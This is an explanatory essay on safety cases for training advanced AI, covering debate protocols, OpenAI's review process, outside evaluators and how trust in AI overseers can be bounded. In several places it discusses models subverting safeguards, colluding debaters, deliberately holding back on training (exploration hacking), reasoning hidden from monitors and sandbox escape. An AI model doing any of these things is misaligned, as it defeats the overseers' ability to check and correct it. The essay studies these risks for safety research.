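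According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must then write a dissent report identifying any flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate a case, such as a security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

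Buhl and colleagues argue from incentives that a well-trained system would be mostly honest. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection because it can't yet show this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company cannot fully rely on alignment during research and depends heavily on security and sandboxes instead. By then, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. A safety case based on containment is easier to test, since researchers can try to break out of a sandbox, but it weakens as the model gets better at breaking out.

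Safety cases in other industries cover a system from its design to the end of its use, including how to reduce each hazard along the way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because their writers have mostly tried to justify finished systems at release instead. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this criticism by making the safety argument during training, when developers can still change the system.

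How far a case can be trusted also depends on the company's record of following it. OpenAI's guidelines say that the programs that grade a model should not see its written reasoning, since the model could learn to make that reasoning look good. Yet graders did see it in some training of recent OpenAI models, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes.

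Outside assessors can check some of this. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One is Apollo Research, which will have six people at the company for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not lead them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so during internal use.
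- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi considers the arrangement valuable but short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The claim about detection may be the hardest to support, because Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed requiring every company to show adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of ability. The criteria for the first level would focus on monitorability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how anyone would enforce the requirement.

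### Who checks the AI overseers

AI systems do much of the judging in all these plans. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a model that imitates human judges decides most debates. At OpenAI, models look for flawed training tasks and attack the company's sandboxes. Companies increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests, but nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. A company could have another AI system check an overseer, but would then need a reason to trust that system too. The problem also carries over from one generation of models to the next, because once systems are more capable than people, models will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors.

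One way to stop the regress is to train every overseer directly on human answers. Suppose people are wrong about 3% of the simple questions at the end of debates, and an overseer that imitates them gives a different answer on 2%. The overseer is then wrong on at most 5%. If the next overseer imitates this one instead of people, and differs from it on another 2%, the limit rises to 7%, and after ten generations it is 23%. Training each new overseer on fresh human answers keeps the limit at 5%. This works only for questions that people can answer, so it relies on debate to reduce hard questions to simple ones.

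A developer could also choose overseers too weak to deceive anyone. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether a judge model has the skills to misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in cooperation with the system it judges. But a judge needs some of the same skills to understand what it is judging, and Buhl and colleagues leave open whether the argument would work for very capable judges. Nested oversight raises the overseer's ability in small steps, but in most of the games that Engels and colleagues studied, it still usually failed when the gap in ability between the overseer and the system was large.

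Debate instead gives two systems opposite interests, so that the judge doesn't have to trust either. This protection fails if the systems cooperate, which may be easier for two copies of one model. Debate also assumes that training has made each system try to win, so a developer who used debate to establish this would be arguing in a circle. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an ordinary program that picks sub-claims at random can sometimes replace the opponent. The program has no aims of its own and people can inspect its code, so the regress ends with a program and a person when the argument is simple enough to allow this.

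### What theorists would need to prove

Current proofs about debate treat human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues showed that this sets a minimum number of questions any protocol must ask. A model of the patterns in people's answers could make the first premise hold for longer arguments with a realistic number of questions. Progress would mean a protocol that provably needs fewer questions if human answers follow some stated pattern, along with data showing that they do.

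The first premise also needs a theory of systematic error. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time. If their errors are random, the true answer to every question wins more often than the false one, and enough training still teaches the agent to tell the truth. If judges are always wrong about the same fifth of questions and right about the rest, training teaches the agent to answer that fifth falsely. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so measuring it can't distinguish them.

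Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. One of their suggestions is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. A dishonest debater would benefit from blocking the questions that expose it, so the rules would have to penalise false objections. A useful theorem would show that honest debaters still win when judges are consistently wrong about some limited but unknown set of questions. Experiments would then have to show that real judges' errors stay within that limit.

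For the third premise, theorists need an upper limit on the reward that a system has given up by not exploring. Buhl and colleagues list several possible sources of evidence:

- A trusted model could produce many answers to the same question. If its best answer earns more than the trained agent's, the agent has missed or avoided something.
- Researchers could keep one debater fixed and train the other to beat it. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, it was probably already playing well.
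- They could build models that deliberately hold back, and see which methods expose them.

A trusted model may be too weak to find what a stronger one is hiding. The debater in training may be a copy of the stronger model, so it could hold back too. A method would be progress if it recovered most of the hidden reward from models built to hide it, when the people using the method don't know what is hidden.

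The second premise needs a result showing that a practical training method converges to the intended equilibrium. Resolution, a non-profit research organisation that started in 2026, calls this the problem of reachable equilibria. It hopes for asymptotic guarantees that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Such a guarantee may not include the amounts needed. If the error rate were c divided by the square root of the number of training examples, reaching an error rate of one in 10,000 would take 100 million examples when c is 1 and 10 billion when c is 10. A useful result would therefore include the constant, or an experiment in which errors fall at the predicted rate.

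The last problem is to find stable decompositions for real tasks. The first premise depends on this, and Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence blank. Researchers could take a representative sample of research questions and measure how many have stable arguments and how deep those arguments are. Theorists could also look for a way to turn a fragile argument into a stable one with the same conclusion. Buhl and colleagues also suggest rewarding systems for honesty instead of correctness to relax the need for stability.

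### Who is working on these problems

Buhl and colleagues all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which based the alignment part of its 2025 research agenda on their sketch. The Institute also runs a fund for outside research, which its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put at more than £15 million. A grant of about £5.6 million from OpenAI later helped bring the fund above £27 million. It supports work in fields including computational complexity theory, economics and game theory.

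Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose debate in 2018 and co-wrote the sketch, is now chief scientist of Resolution, which he co-founded, according to 80,000 Hours. Resolution has a $108 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and could receive another $52 million depending on its hiring and computing needs. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't expect to prove guarantees for real neural networks. Its founders don't know of any single approach that is very likely to succeed, so they are supporting several, including learning theory and the Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations.

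Resolution also wants AI systems to carry out much of the research. Its founders argue that theory makes this safer, because a false result would have to survive both a proof and an experiment. They admit that some mistakes would still be very hard to catch, particularly in choosing which theorems are worth proving. Resolution must therefore be able to judge these systems' work before it uses them to design better oversight.

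### The case for working on something else

Someone who favours formal verification could object that debate leaves too much uncertainty. A proof about a program covers every input within its scope and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Resolution's founders agree that the ideal would be to prove a superintelligent system safe before building it, but they expect to settle for much less. Someone would have to define honest research mathematically before a computer could verify it. Verifying the software that contains the agent is more realistic, and would support the fifth premise, since the limit on the damage each mistake can do depends on the agent being unable to escape.

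The argument for interpretability is that debate rewards a system for its answers without examining its reasons. A reliable way to read a model's internal activity could reveal a planned betrayal before the first harmful act, as a high-stakes setting requires. Buhl and colleagues partly agree, since they strongly expect that ruling out exploration hacking will take new methods of looking inside models. OpenAI has also hired Goodfire, an interpretability company, to study its training runs. But present methods, including the Alignment Research Center's, are still far from providing a guarantee.

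A developer could use evidence from both debate and interpretability in one safety case. If the argument from each had a 30% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 9%. The flaws would not be independent if researchers trained their interpretability tools on examples of dishonesty labelled by the same people who judged the debates. A form of dishonesty that those people consistently failed to recognise could undermine both arguments.
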